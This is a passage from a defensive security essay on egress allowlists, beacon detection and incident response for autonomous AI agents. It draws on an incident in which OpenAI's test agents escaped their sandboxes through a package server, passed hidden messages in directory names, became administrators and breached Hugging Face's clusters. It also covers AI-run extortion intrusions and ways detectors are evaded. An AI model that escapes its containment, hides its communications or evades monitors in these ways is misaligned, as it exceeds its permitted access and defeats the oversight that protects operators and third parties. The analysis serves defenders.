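To find flaws that could defeat a boundary, Anthropic asks partners to first have the model under test look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is a much better test, but a clean result shows only that the model found nothing in the time it had. An afternoon of testing on May 8 could have failed to find a way out, even though the agents succeeded 18 days later.

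An operator can find a missing control without an attack by going through the allowlist and writing down where each service can connect and who or what can make it do so. For OpenAI's package server, this would have shown that every container that installed software could make the server connect to most of the internet.

### Testing the remedies against the incident

GitLab's four recommendations apply to any system that runs untrusted code behind an allowlist, including AI testing environments and the machines that automatically build and test software.

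It recommends limiting the proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves. This would have had the largest effect on the OpenAI incident. Neither the bug tracker that agents reached on July 8 nor the cloud application they used as a launchpad is a package registry, so a firewall around Artifactory could have refused both connections even though the agents had found a flaw in Artifactory itself. The limit has to be outside the server for the same reason that a worker's firewall has to be outside the worker.

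The limit should cover internal addresses too. On June 12, agents made Artifactory send a request to an interface on its own machine and return the response to them. A package server may also be able to contact databases or management systems that its clients cannot.

This remedy is weaker against malicious material on a permitted platform. The malicious package of July 13 came from a software storage platform that the server may have had a good reason to contact. The operator can prevent this by permitting only particular publishers, or by removing the server's live connection to the platform and having a separate system check packages before bringing them in. The package mirror in the worked policy uses the second method.

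**Blocking unused functions.** A container that installs software only needs to download files, so GitLab recommends blocking the proxy's management functions, its settings and the function that exchanges an expiring token for a new one. That last function did not properly check that the old token was genuine, which allowed the agents to become administrators on June 26.

OpenAI applied a version of this remedy when it rebuilt the server. Blocking the functions used in the known attack stopped that attack, and the July 6 attempts failed. But agents then misused the part of the server that fetches packages from outside, which a caching server needs. They also rebuilt their message board by creating directories whose names contained the messages. A rule that permitted only downloads would have stopped the message board, because downloading doesn't require creating directories, but it might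 not have stopped the misuse of package fetching. A list of forbidden functions has the same weakness as a list of bad domains, and default deny is a better starting point for both.

GitLab says a package server should be easy to monitor because its normal traffic is uniform. Connections are short, downloads are small and nearly all requests succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outbound data, a series of requests for packages that do not exist, and any call to a management function.

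The agents would have set off several such alerts, because they used management functions, created administrator accounts and installed extensions. They first wrote a file to the server on April 20, so an alert on any write by a container could have given warning more than eleven weeks before the July escape. The log also has to be kept outside the server. Someone also has to act on the alerts, and OpenAI's staff saw some of the early signs without stopping the tests.

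GitLab's last recommendation is to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were on the public internet. Few operators would give all users of a public server the same login, or let anonymous visitors write to it. OpenAI's containers shared a login until the rebuild. Even afterwards, agents could create directories on the server without logging in and obtain access tokens valid for a year.

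Installing updates promptly is part of the same standard. On July 19, agents took control of a machine running Artifactory by adapting a recently published attack on Linux, its operating system. An operator who regarded that machine as exposed would have had a stronger reason to install the fix early. Updates could not have prevented the attacks on unreported flaws, so they work best together with a limit on the server's own connections.

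### The network changes at OpenAI

On July 20, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its research containers, at least initially. It cut off their access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also reduced the web cache's connections, deleted the private network links between the containers and the cache, and prevented anyone from creating new internet-facing load balancers.

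The permanent rules, which OpenAI announced in August, address borrowed reach by denying high-risk or untrusted workloads "direct or transitive Internet access". Transitive access is the difference between reach(W) and direct(W) in the notation above. These workloads may get internet content only from a service that provides cached copies, and only if a particular task needs it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the workloads can still contact.

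OpenAI has two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. The outer layer would matter if agents again took control of the machine beneath their sandbox. But if both layers permit the same vulnerable service, an intruder who takes control of that service can get past both, unless the outer layer also limits the service's own connections. OpenAI says it aims to ensure that taking over one workload or one supporting service is not enough, by itself, to reach the internet or another internal network.

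OpenAI is adding systems to detect intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data on the connections it still permits. It is also building tools that use its own models to test the boundaries regularly. These tests are useful because network rules change often, and a new link between two internal systems can let a workload reach more destinations without anyone editing its allowlist.

The cache matters because reading a stored copy of a web page sends nothing to the outside world, while a live fetch sends an outside server a request that can contain data. OpenAI will permit live fetching for other research workloads case by case, under the same security controls. On May 26, agents with access to the old web cache took about an hour to get from their first requests for Hugging Face datasets to a working relay.

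## Is detection fast enough for an autonomous intruder?

A beacon detector has to wait for a pattern to repeat. If it needs n connections to judge their regularity, and the compromised machine connects once every T seconds, it cannot raise an alert until about n × T seconds after the callbacks begin. Stopping the intruder takes longer still:

```
earliest alert   = n * T
intruder stopped = n * T + wait for the next analysis
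                         + time to decide + time to act
```

If a detector needs 20 evenly spaced connections before it alerts (n = 20), it takes 100 seconds to detect a beacon that calls every five seconds, 20 minutes for one that calls every minute, and 20 hours for one that calls every hour. A smaller n gives faster alerts but more false alarms, because harmless software produces three evenly spaced connections far more often than twenty.

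The other terms can matter more than n × T. A tool that reads its logs once an hour may take most of an hour to notice a beacon that repeats every five seconds, even though the logs held enough evidence in under two minutes.

A long interval between beacons slows both the intruder and the detector. If commands reach the machine only when it calls, a detector that needs 20 connections allows about 20 exchanges of commands and results, whatever the interval. Twenty exchanges are enough to do a lot of damage, especially since each can contain many commands. The credential theft that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed took 86 seconds, less time than a beacon that calls every five seconds needs to make 20 calls.

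### Two intrusions that Sysdig recorded

The marimo intrusion began at 18:23:44 UTC on May 10, 2026, when the intruder connected to a terminal that the notebook exposed to the internet. Thirty seconds later, the intruder was searching the machine for credentials. The intruder found two cloud credentials and, according to Clark, first used one of them at 19:26:31, 48 minutes after the notebook session ended.

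An AI agent used a login key from the cloud account's secrets store to run eight short sessions on a bastion, a gateway server through which administrators reach internal machines. In 113 seconds it explored the server, found a database password and copied the contents of an internal database, finishing at 19:32:23.

Clark says the whole intrusion took under an hour, but his timestamps span 69 minutes. Most of that was the pause before the intruder used the stolen credentials. After the pause, the victim had less than six minutes to react.

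The intruder also sent the cloud account 12 requests for stored secrets from 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, to evade alerts that count requests per address. Those addresses were on the attacker's side, so the requests did not pass through an egress filter at the victim's boundary. An alert that counts requests per credential would have been harder to evade, because 12 such requests in 22 seconds are unusual however many addresses they come from.

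Beaconing detection would probably have found nothing, because the intruder connected inward to the notebook, the cloud account and the bastion, and Clark reports no callback from any of them. Runtime detection on the notebook had a better chance. An alert when the terminal session opened credential files would have come about an hour before the credentials were first used, which is long enough for someone to revoke them.

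The other case did involve a callback. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent got in through a flaw that let anyone run code on the server. It searched for keys to AI services and cloud accounts, copied Langflow's own database and probed the internal network. It then created a scheduled task that contacted the intruder's server every 30 minutes.

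At that interval, a detector that needs 20 connections takes ten hours. The delay mattered less in this case because the task, as Clark reproduces it, only requested a page and ignored the reply, so it could show the intruder that the server was still running but could not deliver commands. The agent sent commands to the server through the same flaw it had used to get in, so blocking the callback would not have ended its control.

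The agent's real target was a separate server, which ran a MySQL database and a service that stores settings for other programs. It logged in to the database from the compromised Langflow machine, using administrator credentials. It encrypted all 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. The encryption key appeared once in the program's output, and the agent never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying.

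Default-deny egress rules on the Langflow machine would have blocked both the callback and the connection to the outside database. They would not have protected the database from an attack launched elsewhere, because its login port was open to the internet. In a code comment, the agent claimed to have backed up the data to an outside server. Clark found no evidence of such a copy, so it is unclear whether there was any exfiltration for a filter to stop.

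It is also unclear how much a person directed the attack. Clark concludes that a language model drove it from start to finish, and the best evidence is how the agent handled mistakes. When a login with a newly created account failed, the agent worked out the likely cause and sent a corrected program 31 seconds later. But Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the database credentials came from, so a person may have chosen the target and supplied the credentials.

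There is similar doubt about the payment address in the ransom note. It is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from memory, but it also belongs to a working wallet.

Clark advises operators to update Langflow, keep cloud and AI-service keys out of its environment, and never expose a database's administrator account to the internet. He also recommends egress controls to stop callbacks and connections to outside databases, and monitoring for scheduled tasks that make network calls. This monitoring doesn't depend on repeated connections, because it can raise an alert when the intruder creates the task.

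The table compares these cases with the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Intrusion | Callback interval | Earliest alert with n = 20 | Speed of the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo | No callback reported | None | 69 minutes from first connection to stolen database |
| JADEPUFFER | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 31 seconds from a failed login to a fix |
| Hugging Face | 5 seconds | 100 seconds | About 8 hours from first command to cluster administrator |

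Hugging Face therefore had the traffic whose timing was easiest to detect, and the most time to detect it. But the control program called Hugging Face's own platform, where such traffic looked normal, and this made detection harder. Other signs were available, and both companies involved had some of them well before they understood what was happening.

### How two companies noticed the same attack

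| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Agents kept doing both in June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find open services | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test run |
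| July 5 | OpenAI investigated an alert after its package server failed, and found that intruders had administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It removed the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company yet knew the source |
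| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual identity-related requests inside its own cloud | OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left on another service | The two companies connected their investigations |

The last connection came almost by accident, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI reports that the July 19 alert concerned an attack on its own systems which played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that outbound traffic to Hugging Face ever set off an alert.

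OpenAI had some warnings earlier than the table shows. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he and others who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to map the network, but found no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May 13 event, although the researchers found activity beyond what it described.

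*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting that two employees told executives OpenAI was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

The June 27 alert is the most useful of these for judging detection, because almost every technical step worked. The tool detected the port sweep, and responders found both the message board and the use of the package server as a route through the network. They then decided that the test could continue. The alert was easy to explain away because hacking was expected in a hacking test. A faster detector would not have changed that decision. It also would not have changed the response to the July 5 alert, because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for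 incident response still did not understand what the communication between agents meant.

Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the delay to poor correlation and the low priority of alerts. For example, a worker may query the metadata service, a new privileged pod may start, and a new device may join the VPN. Each event can have an innocent explanation, but an intrusion becomes much more likely if all three happen within a few hours and involve the same credentials.

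Hugging Face uses a large language model to separate real signals from noise in its security records. The company says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, likewise argues that the separate anomalies were only noise until the system connected them.

The agents ran their first command on a worker on Saturday, July 11, at 16:07 UTC, and shortly before midnight they obtained the credential that made them cluster administrators. Their last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place on Monday at 14:14, according to the company's timeline as quoted by Schneier on Security. An alert on Monday would have come about a day and a half too late to keep them from becoming administrators, though it could still have limited how long they stayed.

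Hugging Face also used language models to analyse its record of the attack, and says this took hours instead of days. It lost some time at first because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

Flow logs helped with a narrower task, the search for bulk copying from the internal database. They can rule out one large theft much more easily than many small ones. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the absence of bulk extraction in the logs does not mean that no data left the network. OpenAI later reported that the control program had indeed uploaded limited results from the dataset server's database, along with the details of each worker.

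### Alerting on the first contact

A defender can avoid waiting for a beaconing pattern by alerting the first time a workload contacts a new destination. The detector keeps a list of the destinations each workload has contacted over, say, the past month, and reports any connection to a destination not on the list.

In the JADEPUFFER case, this would have detected the scheduled task's first call, cutting the delay from ten hours to at most 30 minutes. It could also have reported the Langflow machine's first connection to the outside database, before the agent changed anything there.

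The same idea works for credentials. In the marimo case, an alert on the first request that used a stolen cloud credential from an unfamiliar network would have come at 19:26:31, less than six minutes before the agent finished copying the database. A person could hardly investigate in that time, but an automatic rule could cancel the credential.

First-contact alerts would have missed the control channel at Hugging Face because the workers had always contacted their own company's platform. Elastic recommends alerting on several outcomes, including access to credential files, unusual destinations and programs that set themselves to restart. It advises against trusting everything a worker or AI agent starts just because the parent program is legitimate. The Hugging Face control program collected cloud credentials every time it started on a worker, so an alert on that step could have detected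 it.

Faster alerting also produces more alerts. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, uses the agents' 181 VPN enrolments to illustrate how alerting can fail. A monitoring system can discover every new device and still be useless if no rule marks a sudden surge as urgent, or if the alert goes to a channel that staff muted during the previous flood of alerts.

An autonomous intruder makes that flood of alerts worse because it tries many approaches at once, and a single intrusion can set off hundreds. Grouping the alerts by machine and credential gives the responder one case to read. SANS describes a post-mortem of the incident, written for heads of security, that recommends tuning detection for activity in parallel bursts, which leaves a very different record from a person working through systems one at a time.

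### Staff who can act at weekends

The agents took control of Hugging Face's clusters on a Saturday night. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. Roughly eight hours passed between the first command and the theft of the administrator credential, so a responder who understood the signal on Saturday evening could have cut the agents off in time.

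OpenAI's experience shows the limits of this remedy. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and staff investigated the first two promptly. On June 27, they knew a good deal about what was happening but had no rule requiring them to stop the test.

OpenAI has since written a rule for responding to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Previously, a test continued unless responders had a reason to stop it. The new rule would probably have led to a pause on June 27, because the alert was real.

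The two half-hours add up to an hour, which would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face's administrator credential but too slow to stop the last six minutes of the marimo intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement itself, after it knew what to look for, and a page would have helped only if the responders had acted on it.

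Only the company that runs the agent can do this kind of monitoring. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning during the attack. The monitoring also adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The post-mortem that SANS describes recommends that, before any incident, named people be given the authority to shut an agent down. If a responder has to find an executive on a Sunday, the search adds hours to the "time to decide" in the formula.

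### Isolating a workload automatically

Software can remove most of the human delay by isolating a suspicious workload itself. A typical sequence would go as follows:

1. A control outside the workload blocks its new connections and ends the existing ones, leaving only a channel for investigators.
2. The scheduler stops sending it jobs and restarts the unfinished ones on a clean machine.
3. The identity system cancels the workload's credentials and refuses to issue new ones.
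4. The software saves a copy of the machine's memory and disk, then pages a person.

Ending existing connections matters because a new rule may apply only to new ones, as with some Kubernetes plugins. Cancelling credentials matters even more. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and the means to decrypt it in a readable part of the package server's storage, where earlier agents had left them. They used the key to create a new administrator credential. They did not need a program running on the server to get back in, so isolating a machine would not have shut them out.

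The third step, cancelling the credential, is also the most likely to cause trouble, because it stops every worker that shares the credential. To isolate one worker at a time, an operator has to give each worker its own identity first.

Isolation is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that immediate isolation prevents compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of isolating a clean workload:

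```
isolate if  p * L > (1 - p) * C
that is, if p > C / (C + L)
```

The figures below are invented, with the same L of $100,000 in each case.

| Workload | Cost of a wrong isolation | Isolate if the alert is more likely real than |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 identical document workers | $100 | 0.1% |
| A package server that many teams share | $20,000 | 17% |
| A service that answers all customers' requests | $300,000 | 75% |

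Detectors rarely reach the higher thresholds. In the earlier example based on MORTON's error rates, an alert has about a 3 percent chance of being real. By the table's figures, that is high enough to justify isolating a document worker but far too low to justify taking down the package server. For the server, the defender needs stronger evidence, such as a new administrator account that nobody requested, or several related signals.

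An autonomous intruder raises L because it can do more in the minutes before a person responds. The loss can also be permanent. Sysdig reports that the operator behind JADEPUFFER later used ransomware to destroy trained AI models, which can cost more than $500,000 each to train. If a machine can overwrite the only copy of such a model, weaker evidence is enough to justify isolating it. A backup that the machine cannot change is better because it lowers L and leaves more time to investigate.

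The operator can also lower C. A worker that processes one document at a time loses a few minutes' work when it stops, and a training run that saves its progress can resume from the last saved point. Blocking only a workload's internet access is often less disruptive than stopping it, and may be enough until a person looks at the alert. AWS's advice to stop traffic only when it is very likely harmful makes more sense for the shared package server than for a single replaceable worker.

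For example, OpenAI's rebuilt package server came back about five and a half hours after responders opened the July 5 incident, and the hacking tests resumed within two days. Pausing those tests on June 27 might have caused a similar delay. That delay would have been minor compared with the intrusion that followed, though the responders could not have known how large L would turn out to be.

An intruder can also exploit automatic isolation. If one malicious document causes the system to isolate a worker, someone who uploads hundreds of them can take the whole service offline. The operator can limit this by capping the number of automatic isolations per hour and requiring a person to approve any beyond that, but an intruder could use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack. Blocking the account that uploaded the documents would deal with the cause more directly.

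### What a 35-second halt stops

OpenAI responded slowly in July partly because it could not easily find everything it had to stop. It halted the active tests soon after the July 19 alert and began disabling them elsewhere. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. OpenAI then began building tools to identify and stop tests by workload, agent or task.

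OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the formula at the start of this section, that figure covers only the time to act, not the time to notice a problem or decide that it is serious. Such a system would not have changed the outcome of the June 27 alert, because nobody gave a halt order.

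Halting a model's output stops it from choosing further steps, but does not by itself end programs the agent has already started on other people's machines. The control program on Hugging Face's workers would have kept checking for commands. The halted model would have sent no new ones, but agents in other jobs shared the same tools and stolen credentials, so each of those jobs would have needed its own halt order.

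The victim cannot give that order. Hugging Face had to remove the programs, rebuild the machines and revoke the credentials itself.

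## Can malicious callbacks be told from normal AI traffic?

Beacon detectors treat machine-like regularity as a warning sign, but normal traffic from an AI agent can also be regular. The agent queries a model for its next step, calls a tool and sends the result back to the model, and it may repeat this loop all day. Flagging all of this traffic gives the security team more alerts than it can read, while safelisting it means the team will miss an intruder whose callbacks look the same.

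Much of this traffic consists of calls to remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026). Under the current specification, an agent sends every message as a new web request to a single address on the tool's server (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). A compromised machine that repeatedly fetches instructions from one server produces a similar pattern of requests.

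### A test in which everything scored zero

Sohail tested whether two common detectors, RITA and Suricata, would mistake MCP traffic for malware. Suricata compares traffic with a library of known attack patterns. For the test, a program imitated eleven kinds of traffic in a closed network.

| Traffic imitated | Profiles | Pattern of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Person browsing | 1 | Random intervals |
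| Background automation | 1 | Random intervals, with a mean of 10 |
| Malware calling its C2 server | 2 | Regular; one sends about 10 requests a second |
| One agent calling tools | 1 | Uneven pauses while the model thinks |
| Several agents working together | 2 | Fast and regular; one adds 20 percent jitter |
| Agent starting up | 1 | A burst, then nothing |
| Variations on agent traffic | 3 | Requests that share a connection, a false browser name, or large responses |

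Sohail ran each profile under three conditions. In the first, encryption hid the content and left only addresses, sizes, timing and the opening handshake visible. In the second, a gateway decrypted the traffic for the sensors. The third used no encryption. Sohail ran each profile five times under each condition, for 60 seconds each time, for a total of 165 runs.

RITA gave every profile a beacon score of 0.0 under every condition. Suricata, with 44,236 active rules, raised no alerts on the encrypted or the decrypted traffic. Two agent profiles set off a few alerts when they ran without encryption, and Sohail traced these alerts to a header missing from the test program's requests. The reported average of 0.25 alerts per run must be an error, because an average over five runs has to be a multiple of 0.2.

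Sohail concludes that neither tool can detect ordinary agent traffic, so a hijacked agent could send data out through MCP without triggering an alert. The Suricata result supports part of this. Decryption exposed tool names, database queries and file paths, but no rule in the library covered them, so decrypting traffic achieves little until somebody writes rules for MCP. However, Sohail sent no malicious MCP messages, so the test can't show whether the existing rules would recognise a known attack command inside one.

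The RITA result is much weaker, because the simulated malware, a textbook beacon, also scored 0.0. Each malware run left fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to score. Sohail acknowledges this for the malware but treats the agents' zeros as a real gap in detection. The agents' runs were just as short, so their zeros don't show whether RITA can detect them.

The single-agent profile sends a request about every 5.1 seconds on average, so a one-minute run contains about 12 requests. Even if every request had opened its own connection, RITA would have had hardly more records than it had for the malware. The runs were also too short for RITA's duration score, which counts hours.

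Another explanation Sohail gives for the agents' zeros is that pauses for the model's reasoning give the intervals high skewness and deviation, which lowers the score. We can check this with the single-agent profile, which draws its intervals from a lognormal distribution. The logarithms of the intervals therefore follow a bell curve, here with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

```
Q1 = e^(1.5 - 0.674 * 0.5) = 3.20 seconds
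Q2 = e^1.5                 = 4.48 seconds
Q3 = e^(1.5 + 0.674 * 0.5) = 6.28 seconds

Bowley skewness = (3.20 + 6.28 - 2 * 4.48) / (6.28 - 3.20) = 0.17
```

That skewness is low. In the earlier worked example, the beacon's skewness was -0.14 and the browsing person's was 0.74, so the agent's intervals are about as symmetrical as the beacon's. The agent's median absolute deviation is about 1.5 seconds, or a third of its median interval, compared with 5 percent for the beacon and 94 percent for the person. Intervals like these might produce a middling score, but they do not explain a score of exactly zero. Skewness explains even less about the score for the agents working together, which was also 0.0 even though their requests were regular by design.

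The study also has smaller problems. The simulated person and the simulated automation draw their intervals from the same type of distribution, so the test has no convincing human control. The start-up profile imitates an opening exchange that the July 2026 version of MCP removed. Sohail gives the alert threshold as 0.8 in the text and 0.85 in a chart, and attributes both to the US cybersecurity agency CISA without citing a document. RITA's own settings, listed on pkg.go.dev, set the high category at 0.8.

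RITA can flag an irregular beacon when it has enough data, as it did in the earlier Active Countermeasures test with 25 percent jitter. A fair comparison would record real agents and real malware for at least a day each, check that both produced enough connection records, and then compare their scores. Until somebody does this, we won't know whether RITA would ignore agents, as Sohail thinks, or flood the security team with alerts about them.

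### Hundreds of requests in one log entry

The faster malware profile sent about 600 requests per run but left fewer than 12 connection records. Web software commonly sends many requests through one connection. Zeek, which writes the logs RITA reads, makes one entry per connection and does not record the time of each request.

Flow logs record connections rather than individual requests. A control program that asks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day. These appear in the log as 17,280 evenly spaced entries if each request opens a new connection, but as a single entry if they all use the same one. With a single entry, a detector that works from flow logs has no intervals to measure.

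Active Countermeasures' *Long Connections* gives a real example of such an entry, for a connection that stayed open for 86,222 seconds, or almost 24 hours. Zeek normally writes the entry when the connection ends, so an intruder's channel can stay out of the log for as long as it is open. Corelight's *Long Connections*, an add-on for Zeek, writes interim entries after ten minutes, half an hour, an hour and so on.

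RITA lists long connections separately from its beacon scores. An analyst can also add up the connection time between each pair of machines, which helps if a program keeps closing one connection and opening another. In the same Active Countermeasures recording, one pair made 543 connections of about 103 seconds each, which would not stand out individually but total more than 15 hours.

Searching for long connections also produces false alarms on AI workloads. An agent can open an MCP stream to receive notice of changes to a tool, and the stream stays open until one side closes it. The MCP specification encourages the server to send a small message now and then to keep an idle stream from being cut off. In a connection log, such a stream closely resembles a channel that an intruder keeps open to send commands later.

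For agents, a log of individual requests is better than a flow log, but only a gateway that decrypts the traffic can produce one. Defenders who do not want to decrypt can record the size and time of every packet. This takes far more storage than a flow log, but it preserves the timing pattern within each connection.

### What encrypted packets give away

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how much packets reveal about what an agent is doing. They recorded real AI agents carrying out 3,114 tasks. In 416 of these, the agent did something harmful in a controlled setting, either attacking a practice website, writing malicious code or trying to get out of a sandbox. They then used 13 existing traffic-analysis methods to try to pick out the harmful tasks from the size, direction and timing of the packets, without the addresses.

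The test set contained 189 harmless tasks and 20 harmful ones, so a program that called everything harmless would have been right 90.4 percent of the time. All 13 methods were right more than 90 percent of the time, but seven of them missed more than half of the harmful tasks. Deep Fingerprinting, originally a method for working out which website somebody is visiting, found 17 of the 20 harmful tasks and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. With only 20 harmful tasks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

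Four methods found nearly all the website attacks but none of the malicious code or sandbox escapes. An attack on a website consists of network traffic, including scans and repeated probes that few harmless tasks produce. An agent writing code mostly exchanges messages with its model, whether the code is malicious or harmless. This supports Sohail's assumption that a hijacked agent's traffic may differ from normal traffic only in its content.

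The recordings cover agents that misbehaved, not malware that calls an intruder's server, so the error rates may not apply to beacons. Hiding the addresses also made the task harder than a defender's, because a defender could see when traffic goes to a new destination, which is often the best clue.

Identifying which agent produced some traffic is easier than judging whether the agent's behaviour is harmful. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that identifies agents from encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, reports that AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866. AgentPrint's designers chose queries that bring out each agent's speciality, because many everyday queries leave few distinctive traces. Its accuracy on ordinary use is therefore probably lower.

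Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) were more pessimistic. They thought it was structurally difficult to distinguish agents from other automated or human activity, and expected it to get harder as developers design agents to blend in. Even perfect identification would not show whether an agent had been hijacked, because it would still be identified as the same agent.

### Why rare beacons produce mostly false alerts

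The earlier example with MORTON's error rates gave about 30 false alerts for every real one. The same calculation works for any detector. Let b be the share of source-destination pairs that really are malicious beacons, d the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of harmless pairs that it flags by mistake:

```
share of alerts that are real = b*d / (b*d + (1 - b)*f)
```

Suppose a large network has a million pairs, ten of them malicious, and the detector finds 99 percent of beacons and flags 0.1 percent of harmless pairs. It would produce about ten correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1 percent of the alerts would be real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take one analyst about a month of full-time work.

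These invented error rates are optimistic. At the 1 percent false-positive rate in MORTON's test, a million harmless pairs would produce 10,000 false alerts. Elastic gives even its "high confidence" beaconing alert a low severity, which makes sense if most regularly timed traffic is harmless.

The same detector is more useful on a server whose allowlist permits 50 source-destination pairs.

| | Whole network | Clean server | Server with a beacon |
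|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Real beacons | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected correct alerts | 9.9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Expected false alerts | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the detector runs once a day, it raises a false alert on the clean server about every 20 days, so the server's owner has time to investigate each one properly. On the compromised server, about 95 percent of the expected alerts are correct.

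Looking at one server at a time makes the work manageable but doesn't make the alerts more reliable, because the owner doesn't know in advance which kind of server it is. A company with 20,000 such servers again has a million pairs. If ten of those pairs are beacons, the company gets the same 1,000 false alerts, and each alert is still only 1 percent likely to be real.

The allowlist does cut false alerts by nine-tenths. If each of those servers could contact 500 destinations, the company would have ten million pairs and about 10,000 false alerts.

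People who know all 50 pairs can also set a separate limit for each. Requests every 17 minutes are normal for the clock server but may not be between a customer-service model and a storage bucket. If this knowledge cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the company with a million pairs gets about ten false alerts alongside its ten real ones.

An allowlist also forces any remaining beacons to use permitted destinations, as the control program at Hugging Face did. Beacons are hardest to tell from normal traffic there, so the detector would probably find far fewer than 99 percent of them.

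### Does an AI agent have normal behaviour?

Setting a separate limit for each pair requires a baseline, a record of what a machine normally does. In *Agentic AI tooling*, a post for Sysdig, Magallon (2026) argues that "traditional behavioral baselines do not work for AI agents". A web server opens the same files and contacts the same hosts every day, so any change stands out, but an agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task. Agents also routinely run commands, read files and open outside connections, all of which are suspicious on a web server.

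Magallon would restrict the agent to a sandbox and treat any attempt to cross its boundary as the anomaly. He would also add rules for actions that are always suspicious, such as reading login keys, and log each tool call with its arguments. Sysdig sells such detection rules, but it also sells products that depend on baselines, so the argument counts against part of its own business.

Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, takes the opposite view. He recommends first observing agents' connections without interfering, then using the results to define normal destinations for each agent's role. But he says the six agents he runs on a small computer at home needed constant tuning to keep them to their assigned sources, because they kept trying to look elsewhere.

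IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* reports that staff at AttackIQ, a company that tests security defences, also advise learning what is normal first. But one of them, Jon Baker, says an attacker's agent may not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He suggests examining what happened before and after a suspicious request, because an intruder usually has to gain more privileges or set up a way back in before moving on.

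None of these companies gives error rates for its approach. Li and colleagues compared the mix of steps that agents took in different tasks, and found that tasks of the same kind were about 15 percent closer to each other than tasks of different kinds. An agent's role therefore gives some information about its behaviour, but a 15 percent difference is a weak basis for deciding that a particular action is abnormal.

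The disagreement is smaller if we consider the order of an agent's actions separately from the list of destinations it may contact. Magallon argues convincingly that the order varies too much to predict. But the list can stay fixed for months, and his sandbox boundary is in effect a baseline written in advance. Schiffer's observation period is a reasonable way to draft that list, provided a person reviews it. Otherwise, any destination that an intruder or a wandering agent contacted during that period would be treated as normal.

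Many AI workloads also repeat one job, unlike general-purpose agents. A server that answers questions with a trained model, or a worker that summarises uploaded documents, is far more like Magallon's web server than like a programming agent. The document worker in the earlier policy, for example, contacts the same five services in much the same way for every document.

A defender can compare the outbound traffic of a document-processing worker with the amount of work it does. If the worker normally makes three requests to the model API per document, 300 requests for 100 documents are normal, even if they come at regular intervals. Requests that continue every five seconds while no documents are waiting need an explanation. An intruder can evade this check by calling only when the worker is busy, but then has to wait for customers to submit work before sending each command.

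A programming or research agent has no such fixed ratio. The timing of its requests is unlikely to help defenders much, so they have to rely on the sandbox boundary, the log of tool calls and a few rules about credentials.

### Labels for agent traffic

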